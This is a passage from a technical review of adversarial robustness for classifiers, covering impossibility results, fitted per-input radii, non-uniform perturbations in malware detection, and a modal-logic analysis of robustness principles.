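*On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, by Gourdeau and three colleagues, describes what happens when the balls around the data overlap to form one connected region. A chain of overlapping balls then links any two data points, so only a constant rule can have a constant label in every ball. The paper's inputs are strings of bits, and it measures an attack by the number of bits flipped. Its most extreme example is a parity rule, which labels a string by whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. Flipping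 any one of those bits changes the label, so even the true rule fails on every string when the attacker may flip a single bit.

Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that a classifier should be correct throughout the ball rather than constant there. The true rule then meets the requirement however the data are distributed, but it can be hard to learn. Suppose the first two bits of every string in the data are equal and the other bits are random. A rule that copies the first bit and a rule that copies the second agree on every such string, so no amount of data can reveal which one is true. But they disagree if an attacker flips one of those two bits. Whatever a classifier answers on the altered string, it is wrong under one of the rules, so its robust error is at least one half for at least one of them.

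The paper extends this to every nontrivial class of rules. Without assumptions about the distribution of the data, no algorithm can robustly learn such a class from a reasonable number of examples, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. If we assume instead that all strings of $n$ bits are equally likely, an algorithm can robustly learn rules of the form "these particular bits are all 1" when the attacker flips on the order of $\log n$ bits, but not when the number of flipped bits grows faster than that.

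Izza and Marques-Silva object to limiting robustness claims to inputs from the data distribution. They argue that an estimated distribution comes from a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may be wrong, and that it makes strange inputs unlikely without excluding them. This is a good argument against an absolute guarantee. It is weaker against robust accuracy, which is only an estimate of how often inputs from a stated source pass the robustness test.

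### The claim that instability is inevitable

In *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, Turnbull and Čevora build on the fact that no classifier can be robust at every input. They argue that adversarial examples follow from the way computer vision frames its problem. They call a classifier formally unstable if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, some input has a differently labelled input within $\varepsilon$. Computational instability requires this only for $\varepsilon$ above some minimum resolution, which excludes imperceptibly small changes.

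The argument in their main text relies on compactness, which is the wrong property. They claim that a continuous map from a compact space to a discrete set of labels must leave some point without a label or give some point two. A set in $n$-dimensional space is compact if it is bounded and contains all its boundary points. The brightnesses from 0 to 0.4 together with those from 0.6 to 1 form a compact set in two separate pieces. A classifier can label the lower piece "dark" and the upper piece "light". This gives every point exactly one label, and the map is continuous because the pieces are separate.

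The paper's appendix is correct that the argument requires connectedness. "Stable" there means open-neighbourhood robust at every input. Compactness matters for a different question, whether one radius can replace many, which comes up again with finite precision.

A classifier can also be stable by the appendix's definition and formally unstable at the same time. The one-pixel classifier is both when only the brightness 0.5 is removed.

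A classifier on the full cube of possible images cannot avoid either kind of instability, because the cube is both compact and connected. But the photographs within the cube may form separate clusters, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them. The theorem also doesn't explain the paper's opening example, in which faint noise makes a classifier label a clear picture of a pig "airliner", because a classifier whose only unstable inputs were half-faded mixtures would also satisfy the theorem. Turnbull and Čevora partly grant this. They say that a boundary doesn't make a system unstable in the everyday sense, and that people have borderline cases too, such as pictures that could show either a dog or a muffin.

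### How thin the unstable region is

Turnbull and Čevora respond to their own result by saying that instability may be harmless if the unstable region has small measure, because an input picked at random is then unlikely to fall in it. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* notes that the decision boundary itself usually has measure zero. But the inputs that fail at a fixed radius include all those within that radius of the boundary, and for images with thousands of pixels these can be almost all inputs.

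A simple example is a classifier that labels a colour image "light" if the average of its 3,072 values exceeds 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. The boundary between the labels is flat and has no thickness. If every value is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average has a standard deviation of 1/192, or about 0.005. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the average by about six times that, so fewer than one image in ten million keeps its label under attack.

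Turnbull and Čevora argue that higher resolution shrinks the unstable share. They take a small ball around one image, count its copies under the shifts, rotations and reflections that preserve the label, and show that the total volume tends to zero as pixels are added. This bounds only the volume around one image and its copies, not the volume near the whole boundary. In the brightness example, the typical Euclidean distance to the boundary stays near 0.3 as pixels are added, and the change per pixel needed to cross it gets smaller.

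The example is not a freak. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises a group of theorems to this effect: divide a high-dimensional cube or sphere into a few regions of appreciable size, and most points lie near a region other than their own. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give a bound for the cube. Consider a class whose label covers at most half of the cube, and let $U$ be the highest density of its images, where images spread evenly over the cube have density 1. An image drawn from the class is either misclassified or within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$ of another label with probability at least

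$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

With $U = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is 99.97 per cent, although opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart for a CIFAR-10 image.

Photographs are far from evenly spread, and the bound weakens quickly as they become more concentrated. Changing every colour value by 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. At that radius, the bound is informative only if $U$ is below about two billion. Confining each of the 3,072 values to 99 per cent of its range is enough to raise $U$ above ten trillion. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. Diochnos and colleagues cautioned in 2018 that none of the provable bounds then available applied to image distributions.

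The size of the unstable region around photographs has to be measured, and an ordinary network's score of zero on RobustBench shows that it can be very large. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary network was more than 90 per cent confident of a chosen class. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while photographs of one class vary in about 10 by the same measure. They infer that the confident region for each class nearly fills image space, and so passes close to any image. If that is right, exempting low-confidence inputs from the robustness requirement would do little to help such a network meet it, because an image confidently classified as a cat would have images confidently classified as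 a dog nearby.

However, a set can vary in many directions without having a large volume, as scattered points do. The paper's geometric model also leaves a gap between the distance to the confident region and how far an attacker can move. It treats the region as an ellipsoid and puts a random point about 7 away from it, compared with about 22 for a low-dimensional region, but an attacker limited to 8/255 can move only 1.74. A comparison of 18 networks provides better evidence, since those with lower-dimensional confident regions tended to have higher robust accuracy.

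Even a region that really is thin protects a system only against some attackers. If few photographs lie near the boundary, an attacker who must start from a randomly chosen photograph will usually fail, however well he searches around it. An attacker who can choose the photograph will choose one of those near the boundary, and one who can submit any image can use the mixtures along a chain. If only a tiny part of the ball around a photograph has the wrong label, random noise will rarely land there, but gradient-based attacks are designed to find it. Turnbull and Čevora therefore propose denying attackers access to the system or limiting how often they can query it. This makes the search harder, but an attacker can still search on a substitute model and submit only the result.

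## Radii fitted to the data

A radius shared by every input has to be small enough for the place where the classes are closest together, even if they are much further apart elsewhere. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, illustrate this with a drawing of red and blue clusters. Points A and B have different colours and lie close together, while point C belongs to a blue cluster far from any red one. If all three points have large circles, those around A and B overlap, so no classifier can be correct and robust at both. If the circles are small enough to keep A and B apart, C has a small circle too. A classifier whose boundary runs just outside C's circle then scores as well as one whose boundary is ten times as far from C. The obvious remedy is to let the radius grow with the distance to the other class.

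### A classifier that gives up no accuracy

Accuracy depends only on the labels of inputs that can occur in the data. It leaves open what happens in the gaps between clusters, so many equally accurate classifiers have their boundaries in different places. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri choose among them by copying the label of the nearest data point. Suppose there are two classes, + and −. Let $D^+$ be the set of possible data points for which + is the likelier label, $D^-$ the set for which − is likelier, and $D^{1/2}$ the set for which the two are equally likely. Their "neighborhood preserving Bayes optimal classifier" is

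$$g(x) = \begin{cases} + & \text{if } d(x, D^+ \cup D^{1/2}) \le d(x, D^-),\\ - & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is close to the nearest-image rule Yang and colleagues used, but it copies the more likely label, which allows for label noise.

Each data point also has its own region in which the label should stay constant. For $x$ in $D^+$ it is

$$V_x = \{x' : d(x', x) < d(x', D^- \cup D^{1/2})\},$$

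the inputs that are nearer to $x$ than to any data point outside $D^+$. The definition for $x$ in $D^-$ swaps the signs, and a point in $D^{1/2}$ has only itself as its region. These regions are usually not balls, because they stretch further on the side away from the other class. Take one-pixel images with all brightnesses equally likely, and let an image of brightness $x$ be "light" with probability $x$ and "dark" otherwise. The best answer is "dark" below 0.5. An image of brightness 0.3 then has the region from 0 up to 0.4, halfway to the threshold. At 0.49 the region ends at 0.495.

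Theorem 4 in the paper shows that if a classifier has to keep the right label throughout $V_x$, the robust accuracy of $g$ equals the ordinary accuracy of the Bayes classifier, which is the highest possible. This is because every point in $V_x$ is nearer to $x$ than to data whose most likely label is different, so the nearest-data rule gives it the same label as $x$.

According to Theorem 5, if a classifier reaches the Bayes accuracy and keeps its label constant on each region in some other collection, those regions cannot all be strictly larger than the corresponding $V_x$. The one-pixel example contradicts this. Suppose every image darker than 0.5 gets the whole interval below 0.5 as its region, and every lighter image gets the whole interval above it. (The brightness 0.5 has probability zero, so its region can be anything.) The Bayes classifier is constant on each interval, and each interval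 strictly contains every $V_x$ it replaces. The proof wrongly assumes that enlarged regions of opposite labels must intersect, but these two intervals do not.

A slightly different claim holds and serves the same purpose. Any input strictly nearer to $D^+$ than to the rest of the data lies in $V_x$ for some $x$ in $D^+$, and likewise for $D^-$. A classifier that gives every data point its likelier label and is constant on every $V_x$ must therefore agree with $g$, except at ties and near data points whose two labels are equally likely. If another accurate classifier moves the boundary to leave some data points more room, its label must change within the region of some other data point. In this sense $g$ is as robust as an accurate classifier can be, although the regions $V_x$ understate its robustness.

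### How much data the regions need

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri then ask whether familiar learning methods approach $g$ as the training data grows. They shrink the regions a little by requiring $d(x',x) < \kappa\, d(x', D^- \cup D^{1/2})$ for some $\kappa$ below 1. A method passes if its robust accuracy approaches the Bayes accuracy for every such $\kappa$.

One such method, $k$-nearest neighbours, labels an input by majority vote among the $k$ closest of $n$ training points. For ordinary accuracy, it is enough that $k$ grows without limit while $k/n$ shrinks to zero. For these regions, $k$ must also grow faster than $\log n$. The one-pixel example with noisy labels shows why. With a million training images, $\log n$ is about 14. If $k = 14$, a group of 14 neighbouring images near brightness 0.3 has a light majority about 3 per cent of the time by chance. There are about 1,400 separate groups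 of 14 between 0.29 and 0.31, so about 45 of them should have light majorities. Each of these produces a patch of brightnesses that the classifier wrongly labels "light".

As $n$ grows, these patches cover a shrinking share of the interval, so ordinary accuracy recovers. But robustness requires the right label throughout a region, so a single patch breaks it. If $k$ grows only in proportion to $\log n$, a fixed interval below 0.5 contains a patch at least half the time, however large $n$ becomes. When it does, robustness fails for every image whose region includes the whole interval, and these make up a fixed share of all images. If $k$ grows faster than $\log n$, wrong majorities become rare more quickly than new groups appear.

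Histogram classifiers, which cut the input space into cells and take a vote in each, also fail, because a cell in a gap between clusters may never contain any data. Its label is then arbitrary, even though the gap lies inside some data point's region. In a small experiment on overlapping circles with a fifth of the labels wrong, one kernel classifier (a vote weighted by distance) approached the best possible robust accuracy of 80 per cent. Another, whose weights fall off too slowly, had good ordinary accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell as the regions grew. Each measurement was an average over three trials of only 20 test points.

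The results above assume unlimited data. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies finite samples, with an attacker who has the same radius for every input. It finds that for certain radii that shrink as the sample size $n$ grows, such as $n^{-1/2}$, no classifier can learn at the best guaranteed rates for both ordinary and robust accuracy. A learner with limited data can therefore face a trade-off even when there is none in the limit.

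### When one radius is good enough

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, independently arrived at essentially the same classifier and used it to work out when a single radius does no harm. Their margin rate $\Phi(r)$ is the share of the data within distance $r$ of an input that the classifier labels differently. For one-pixel images with a sharp threshold at 0.5 and all brightnesses equally likely, $\Phi(r) = 2r$.

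Let $e$ be the lowest possible ordinary error. No classifier has a robust error below $e$, and the Bayes classifier's robust error is at most $e + \Phi(r)$, because only data near its boundary can add to its ordinary error. Hence

$$e \;\le\; \text{lowest robust error} \;\le\; e + \Phi(r).$$

By Chowdhury and Urner's Theorem 1, the classifier with the lowest robust error is at most $\Phi(r)$ less accurate than the most accurate classifier. In the one-pixel case, a radius of 0.005 lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. If the true labels contain no noise, the two classifiers also disagree on at most a share $\Phi(r)$ of the data. With noisy labels, they can disagree on half of the data even when their errors are nearly equal.

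In Observation 3, Chowdhury and Urner warn against choosing a radius even slightly larger than the margin rate allows. Suppose the data consists of two equally likely points of different classes, a distance $D$ apart. For radii up to $D/2$, the accurate classifier with its boundary halfway between them is perfectly robust. Just above $D/2$, the best achievable robust error jumps to one half, and a constant classifier achieves it despite being wrong half the time. An accurate classifier can achieve it too, by being robust at one point and correct but not robust at the other, although their wording implies that every optimal classifier must disagree with the Bayes classifier on half the data. Once the radius exceeds $D$, every accurate classifier fails at both points, so the constant classifier has a lower robust error than any of them.

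### Four points, two scales

A radius can pass the margin-rate test and still be a poor choice. Chowdhury and Urner give an example with four equally likely points in the plane, labeled by whether they lie above or below height 1.

| Point | Label | Distance to nearest opposite label | Half that distance | Largest shared radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
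| (1, 0.9) | 0 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

A horizontal boundary at height 1 makes no mistakes and is robust at all four points for a radius of 0.1. But it passes only 0.1 above the point (1, 0.9), even though no point of the other class lies within 1.1 of that point. A better boundary stays level on the left and rises to 1.45 on the right. Both boundaries have perfect robust accuracy at radius 0.1, and no boundary can achieve this at a larger radius because the two left-hand points are too close together.

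The adaptive loss that Chowdhury and Urner propose does distinguish them. A classifier fails at a data point if it gives the wrong label, or if its label changes inside the largest ball on which the reference classifier's label is constant. The reference classifier's own label never changes inside that ball, so its adaptive loss equals its ordinary error.

To compute this loss one would have to know the reference classifier, and so the distribution. The sample version uses distances between the available data points instead. If $\rho(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest sample point with a different label, the required radius is $c\,\rho(x)$. For $c \le 1/2$, two balls with different labels cannot overlap. Points $x$ and $z$ with different labels are at least $\rho(x)$ and at least $\rho(z)$ apart, so

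$$c\,\rho(x) + c\,\rho(z) \;\le\; d(x, z).$$

With $c = 1/2$ the rule gives the half-distances in the table. This choice is cautious where classes touch. In a large sample, the nearest data point of the opposite class then lies just across the boundary, so the rule requires a radius of only about half the distance to the boundary.

The same balls can supply extra training data. Chowdhury and Urner draw random points from each ball, give them the label of the centre, and prove that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the result stays accurate if the labels contain no noise. In their experiments they trained small networks with $c = 2/3$, which lets balls of different labels overlap, and tested them with $c = 1/2$. On six small real datasets, the fitted radii always gave or tied for the lowest ordinary error, but gave the lowest adaptive loss only twice. The margins are small. On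 one dataset, the two best error rates correspond to two and three mistakes in 27 cases. They also tested only ten random points per ball, which can miss a region that a deliberate attack would find.

### Radii that differ by feature

The room between classes can also vary with direction. In financial or security data, one input might combine an age, an income and a count of files, and it makes little sense to let all three change by the same amount. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replace the usual condition $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ on the change $\delta$ with

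$$\|\Omega\,\delta\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix. If $\Omega$ is diagonal with entries $\omega_i$, feature $i$ on its own may move by up to $\varepsilon/\omega_i$. Their two-dimensional illustration allows 0.5 horizontally and 0.8 vertically. A circle of radius 0.5 would leave vertical room unused, and one of radius 0.8 would make differently labelled regions overlap sideways.

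There are several ways to choose $\Omega$. One allows larger changes to features that correlate more strongly with the label. Another allows larger changes to features with higher Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a network's output. A third uses the Mahalanobis distance, which is smaller for changes that follow the correlations in the data. In a set of German credit records, for example, the amount borrowed and the time to repay have a correlation of 0.62. For those two features alone, raising both by one standard deviation has a Mahalanobis length of 1.11, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount has a length of 2.29. Both changes have a Euclidean length of 1.41 standard deviations.

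Erdemir and colleagues used each choice in adversarial training, then attacked the resulting networks with other researchers' methods. For Windows malware, the attacks added bytes to real program files without disabling them. For PDF malware, they added, removed and swapped parts of the document. The table gives the share of attacks that failed, using the average size of change that worked best for each form of adversarial training. The "fitted radii" come from the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the class the attacker is trying to imitate.

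| Data | Ordinary training | Equal radii | Fitted radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 73% | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| PDF malware | 11.1% | 87.4% | 92.9% |
| Credit applications | 60% | 70.6% | 71% |
| Social-network spam | 17.5% | 89.6% | 92.5% |

When both kinds of training use the same average size of change, the gap is sometimes wider. On spam at size 0.3, fitted radii stopped 67.9 per cent of attacks and equal radii stopped 58.3 per cent. At size 0.7, fitted radii stopped slightly fewer than equal radii, 89.1 per cent against 89.6, although the paper reports an advantage for fitted radii at every size.

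The largest gain on Windows malware came from knowing which features an attacker can change. Byte-adding attacks affect only three groups of features, and a network trained against changes to those features alone stopped 95.8 per cent of attacks at the largest size tested. At that size, networks trained with equal radii stopped 88.4 per cent, and those trained with $\Omega$ based on statistics of the data or on Shapley values stopped between 88.6 and 89.7 per cent.

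A matrix $\Omega$ gives every input a region of the same shape and size, so this is still fixed-radius robustness, under a distance fitted to the data. A chain of small steps still links any two inputs, as long as every feature can change. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) uses a simple version. It describes each text by two blocks of numbers on different scales, and fixes the radius for each block at 25 per cent of the average size of that block's entries over 24,665 training examples.

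### Training with a radius for each image

Several training methods for neural networks vary the radius from one input to the next. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two early ones. Max-margin adversarial training looks for the right radius for each example while pushing the boundary away from that example, and customized adversarial training sets a separate level of change for each example. Researchers still disagree about how to treat images near the boundary. Some methods weaken the attack on these images during training, while others give them extra weight because they are the most vulnerable.

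In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) picked out CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly but that an attack of only 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual size, could cause it to misclassify. Reducing the training attack on these images to 0.8/255, or removing it, barely changed the network's robustness, and reducing it to 0.8/255 also improved accuracy on unaltered images. Weakening the attack on the other images instead sharply reduced robustness. These results fit the view that the radius should be small near the decision boundary and large elsewhere.

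*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) supports the same conclusion for training with fast one-step attacks. It sorts each batch of images into 32 groups by confidence and changes the training budget of one group at a time to 4/255 or 12/255, while testing at 8/255. A larger budget for high-confidence images slightly improved robustness but sometimes lowered ordinary accuracy, and a larger budget for low-confidence images could make training collapse.

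*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) takes the opposite approach. To save computing time, it attacks only some of the images in each batch, favouring those where the correct class scores only slightly above or below its strongest rival. It assumes that attacks on confidently classified images add little, which seems to contradict what Wang and colleagues found. The two may be compatible, since an image whose correct class has a fairly small lead can still survive an attack of 0.8/255. Wang and colleagues would then count it among the images that need the full attack.

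These methods all base their radii on the network's own boundary or confidence, which change during training, rather than on the distances between classes. On CIFAR-10, given the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, Chowdhury and Urner's rule with $c = 1/2$ would give every training image a radius of at least 0.106, while Wang and colleagues train some images at 0.8/255, or about 0.003. Wang and colleagues' result is good evidence about how to train a network, but it doesn't show that tests of the network should use a smaller radius for those images.

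### What a sample can say about distance

The ideal regions depend on the whole distribution of the data, and Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri acknowledge that nobody can compute them in practice. They could approximate the regions in their experiment only because they used synthetic data. Distances measured from a sample are at least as large as the true ones, since adding a data point can reduce the distance to the nearest opposite label but never increase it.

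When radii are fitted to the data, the true rule can fail the robustness test while a less accurate classifier passes. For example, the data might be five one-pixel images with brightnesses 0.1, 0.3, 0.45, 0.7 and 0.95, with a true threshold between dark and light at 0.5. The light image nearest to 0.45 is at 0.7, a distance of 0.25, so with $c = 1/2$ the radius at 0.45 is 0.125 and the ball reaches up to 0.575. The true rule fails the test at 0.45 because images between 0.5 and 0.575 are light. A classifier with its threshold at 0.575 passes at all five images but mislabels 7.5 per cent of the population. One more light image at 0.52 would cut the radius at 0.45 to 0.035.

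The same problem occurs with real images. On MNIST, every fitted radius would be at least 0.368, yet Jacobsen and colleagues turned some digits into others by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found images that had in effect changed class after changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, less than a third of the smallest fitted radius. More data would help only slowly, because the number of images needed to fill a space evenly grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

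Label noise causes the opposite error. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, almost every image in a large sample has a neighbour with a different label, and the radii shrink towards zero even in the middle of a class. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri avoid this by taking votes over many neighbours. Chowdhury and Urner's guarantee for the sample version assumes there is no label noise.

### An attacker near the boundary

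A budget such as 8/255 describes what an attacker may do, while a fitted radius describes how the classes are arranged. An attacker has no reason to make smaller changes just because an image lies close to another class. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes a case where attackers don't need to make small changes at all. The victim of a malicious program doesn't inspect its bytes, so an attacker can pad the file heavily without making it less useful.

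A fitted radius is small where images of different classes are close together, because an accurate classifier cannot be robust to larger changes at all of them. Suppose two photographs of different classes are 0.02 apart and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.031. The attacker can turn either photograph into the other, so a classifier that labels both correctly is robust at neither. It could protect one only by mislabelling the other. A fitted radius of 0.01 avoids this conflict, whereas a larger radius would penalise the classifier for labelling both photographs correctly. A minimum radius would have the same effect for images close enough to the boundary.

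This is a good reply to the objection that fitted radii are too lenient on poor classifiers, but it doesn't show that the system is safe to use. If every photograph were 0.02 away from a photograph of another class, a classifier could have an adaptive loss of zero and still fail on every photograph under an attack of size 0.031. Anyone who reports a score with fitted radii should also report how large the radii were.

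The reply also assumes that accuracy on both photographs comes first. If one mistake is much worse than the other, an engineer might give up some accuracy to guard against it. In malware detection, for example, attackers disguise malicious files as harmless ones and have little reason to do the reverse, so Erdemir and colleagues applied their training attacks only to the malicious class. Such training can push the boundary towards the harmless files, and some of those close to malicious ones may then set off false alarms. Neither Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's regions nor the adaptive loss allows for a preference between kinds of error, because both take the classifier with the fewest errors as their standard and count every error equally.

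## Robustness as having some open neighbourhood with the same label

Fitted radii still depend on chosen or estimated numbers, such as the fraction $c$ and the distance to the nearest image of another class. Open-neighbourhood robustness needs no such numbers, because an input passes if it lies in the interior of its label's region, however close the edge is. Only inputs exactly on a decision boundary fail, so the definition allows a classifier to have one.

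Whether an image is robust under the open-neighbourhood definition also doesn't depend on how a computer encodes it. Suppose the program running the one-pixel classifier stores the square of each brightness, which moves the threshold between dark and light from 0.5 to 0.25. An image of brightness 0.39 was robust at radius 0.1 before the change, because everything up to 0.49 is dark. Its stored value is now 0.1521, and the ball of radius 0.1 around that value reaches 0.2521, where images are light, so the same image with the same label is no longer robust at that radius. It is robust under the open-neighbourhood definition in both encodings, because squaring a brightness and taking the square root are both continuous, so the re-encoding turns open sets into open sets.

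### Interiors and repeated shrinking

Modal logic adds an operator $\Box$ to ordinary logic, originally to express necessity. In the 1940s the logicians J. C. C. McKinsey and Alfred Tarski studied a topological reading, in which $\Box p$ is true at a point if $p$ is true throughout some open set around it. The region where $\Box p$ is true is the interior of the region where $p$ is true. If $p$ means "the classifier labels this input dark", $\Box p$ means "the classifier robustly labels this input dark". The companion operator $\Diamond$ is defined by taking $\Diamond p$ as short for $\neg\Box\neg p$, so $\Diamond p$ is true at an input if every open set around it contains an input where $p$ is true.

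A fixed radius $r$ also gives an operator $\Box_r$, where $\Box_r p$ is true at $x$ if $p$ is true everywhere in the closed ball of radius $r$ around $x$. In image processing this operation is called erosion, and it belongs to the field of mathematical morphology. Bezhanishvili and van Benthem (2006), in *Modal Logics of Space*, show that modal logic can describe both that field and topology.

The two operators behave differently when we apply them repeatedly. Suppose the input is a sensor reading, which can be any real number, and the classifier answers "normal" for readings from 0 to 1. With $r = 0.1$, repeated shrinking gives

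$$[0,1] \to [0.1,0.9] \to [0.2,0.8] \to [0.3,0.7] \to [0.4,0.6] \to \{0.5\} \to \varnothing,$$

so nothing is left after six rounds. Taking the interior removes the two endpoints the first time and nothing after that:

$$[0,1] \to (0,1) \to (0,1) \to \cdots$$

The second round of shrinking tests whether robustness is itself robust. A reading of 0.15 is robustly normal at radius 0.1, because everything from 0.05 to 0.25 is normal. But if the sensor was off by 0.1 and the true value is 0.05, that value is not robustly normal, because its ball extends below zero.

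Logicians call the law that separates the two operators axiom 4:

$$\Box p \to \Box\Box p.$$

Under the interior operator, if a classifier is robust at $x$, it is also robust at every point in some open set around $x$, because an open set around $x$ is also an open set around each of its other members. Under the fixed-radius operator with radius 0.1, a classifier can be robust at $x$ but not at every point within 0.1 of $x$, because "within 0.1 of" is not transitive. The reading 0.15 is within 0.1 of 0.05, and 0.05 is within 0.1 of −0.05, but 0.15 is not within 0.1 of −0.05.

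The fixed-radius operator satisfies a different law, $p \to \Box\Diamond p$, which logicians call B. The law holds because nearness within a fixed radius is symmetric. If $p$ is true at $x$, then every input near $x$ is also near an input where $p$ is true, namely $x$ itself. The interior operator does not satisfy B. In the one-pixel case, 0.5 is light, but every open set around it contains dark images with entirely dark neighbourhoods. Both operators satisfy $\Box p \to p$, since an input belongs to all its neighbourhoods.

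McKinsey and Tarski also showed that, in every separable metric space with no isolated points, the interior operator obeys exactly the laws of a system called S4, whose chief axioms are $\Box p \to p$ and $\Box p \to \Box\Box p$ (summarised in Goldblatt and Hodkinson, 2019, *Strong completeness of modal logics over 0-dimensional metric spaces*). A space is separable if some countable set of its points comes arbitrarily near every point. The interval of one-pixel brightnesses and the cube of all colour images both meet these conditions, so they have exactly the same laws.

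*Derivational modal logics with the difference modality* treats this as a sign of how poorly these operators tell spaces apart. For robustness, the weakness has a definite cost. If we cut the brightnesses strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 out of the interval, the laws of $\Box$ stay the same, yet a two-label classifier can now be robust at every input, which was impossible before. To express the difference we need another operator, $\mathsf{A}$, for "on every input". The formula

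$$\mathsf{A}(\Box p \lor \Box\neg p) \to (\mathsf{A}p \lor \mathsf{A}\neg p)$$

is a law on connected spaces and on no others. If $p$ means "dark", it states that when every image is robustly dark or robustly not dark, either all images are dark or none are.

### Four principles that cannot hold together

Pichler and Tagliaferri, who use the interior operator in their own logic of classification, name Hornischer's paper as their main inspiration. Hornischer reads $\Box\varphi$ as "the model shows behaviour $\varphi$ on all relevantly similar inputs", without specifying which inputs count as relevantly similar. A behaviour may be a label, such as "classifies this image as a 7", or a compound of several statements, including statements about robustness. A behaviour is globally robust if $\varphi \to \Box\varphi$ is true on every allowed input, which means that the model shows the behaviour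 robustly wherever it shows it at all.

He also leaves open which behaviours are trustworthy and only makes assumptions about them. With $\mathsf{E}$ for "on some input", his four principles are:

- Factivity: $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. If the model shows a behaviour robustly, it shows it.
- Robustness: $\varphi \to \Box\varphi$ for every trustworthy $\varphi$.
- Countermodels: $\neg\varphi \to \mathsf{E}\,\Box\neg\varphi$ for every trustworthy $\varphi$. If the behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
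- Moore-closure: if $\varphi$ is trustworthy, so is $\varphi \lor \Box\neg\varphi$.

The second principle resembles a condition that many philosophers place on knowledge. Someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly a day ago has a true belief but doesn't know the time, because looking a minute earlier would have given them a false belief. Hornischer likewise holds that a correct label doesn't deserve trust if a slightly different input would have changed it. He illustrates the third principle with the label "7". An image halfway between a 1 and a 7 may be a poor example of a non-7, but a clearly written 2 or an all-black image should be a good one.

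Moore-closure, expressed by the formula $\varphi \lor \Box\neg\varphi$, means that either the model already shows $\varphi$ or no similar input would make it do so. In Hornischer's words, the model cannot be "tricked" into $\varphi$. He argues that if we trust a model when it classifies an input as a 7, we should have some assurance that it won't do the same for an input that is almost a 7.

From these principles Hornischer derives $\Diamond\varphi \leftrightarrow \Box\varphi$ for every trustworthy $\varphi$. As soon as one similar input shows the behaviour, all similar inputs show it, so trustworthy behaviour has no decision boundary. The proof is short. Suppose that at some input $s$ the model doesn't show $\varphi$ but could be tricked into it, so that $\neg\varphi \land \Diamond\varphi$ is true at $s$. Let $\psi = \varphi \lor \Box\neg\varphi$. Then $\psi$ is false at $s$, because its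 negation is exactly $\neg\varphi \land \Diamond\varphi$. Moore-closure makes $\psi$ trustworthy, so Countermodels supplies an input $s'$ where $\psi$ is robustly false:

$$\Box(\neg\varphi \land \Diamond\varphi).$$

If a conjunction is robustly true, so is each conjunct, so both $\Box\neg\varphi$ and $\Box\Diamond\varphi$ are true at $s'$. By Factivity, $\Box\Diamond\varphi$ implies $\Diamond\varphi$, which contradicts $\Box\neg\varphi$. No such $s$ can exist, so $\Diamond\varphi$ implies $\varphi$. By Robustness, $\varphi$ implies $\Box\varphi$, and by Factivity, $\Box\varphi$ implies $\varphi$ and hence $\Diamond\varphi$.

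The argument adapts Fitch's paradox, a proof from the 1960s that if every truth can be known, every truth is already known. The proof uses the sentence "$p$ is true and nobody knows it", which can be true but can't be known. Replacing knowledge with robustness gives "the model doesn't show $\varphi$, but this isn't robust", which can be true but can't be robustly true.

### What each operator gives up

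Hornischer tests the principles on actual definitions by setting aside every other condition for trust and counting all globally robust behaviours as trustworthy. All four principles then hold for a fixed radius, and the collapse is the same as in the chain result, where a robust behaviour appears at either all the inputs in a linked cluster or none of them.

Hornischer compares the chain to an argument by the philosopher Timothy Williamson about someone who feels cold at dawn and hot at noon. If the person always knows when they feel cold, and can know it only if they still feel cold a millisecond later, they still feel cold at noon.

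For a fixed radius, law B alone is enough to cause the collapse. If $s'$ shows a robust behaviour and $s$ is within the radius of $s'$, then $s$ shows it too, and by symmetry the same argument applies from $s$ to $s'$. The full theorem is more useful for other notions of nearness, because it shows which principle we must give up.

Hornischer grants that the collapse is harmless when each class forms its own cluster, but he considers it serious because in other tasks many inputs have both classes within $\varepsilon$. The separations Yang and colleagues measured suggest that the collapse is harmless for some standard image collections, if only images like those in the collections count as inputs.

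With open neighbourhoods, Factivity, Robustness and Moore-closure still hold but Countermodels fails, as the one-pixel classifier shows. The dark images form the open set $[0, 0.5)$, so "dark" is a non-trivial, globally robust behaviour. Every image except 0.5 is either dark or robustly not dark. These images also form an open set, so "cannot be tricked into dark" is robust too. It is false only at 0.5, and every open neighbourhood of 0.5 contains other images, so it is not robustly false on any input.

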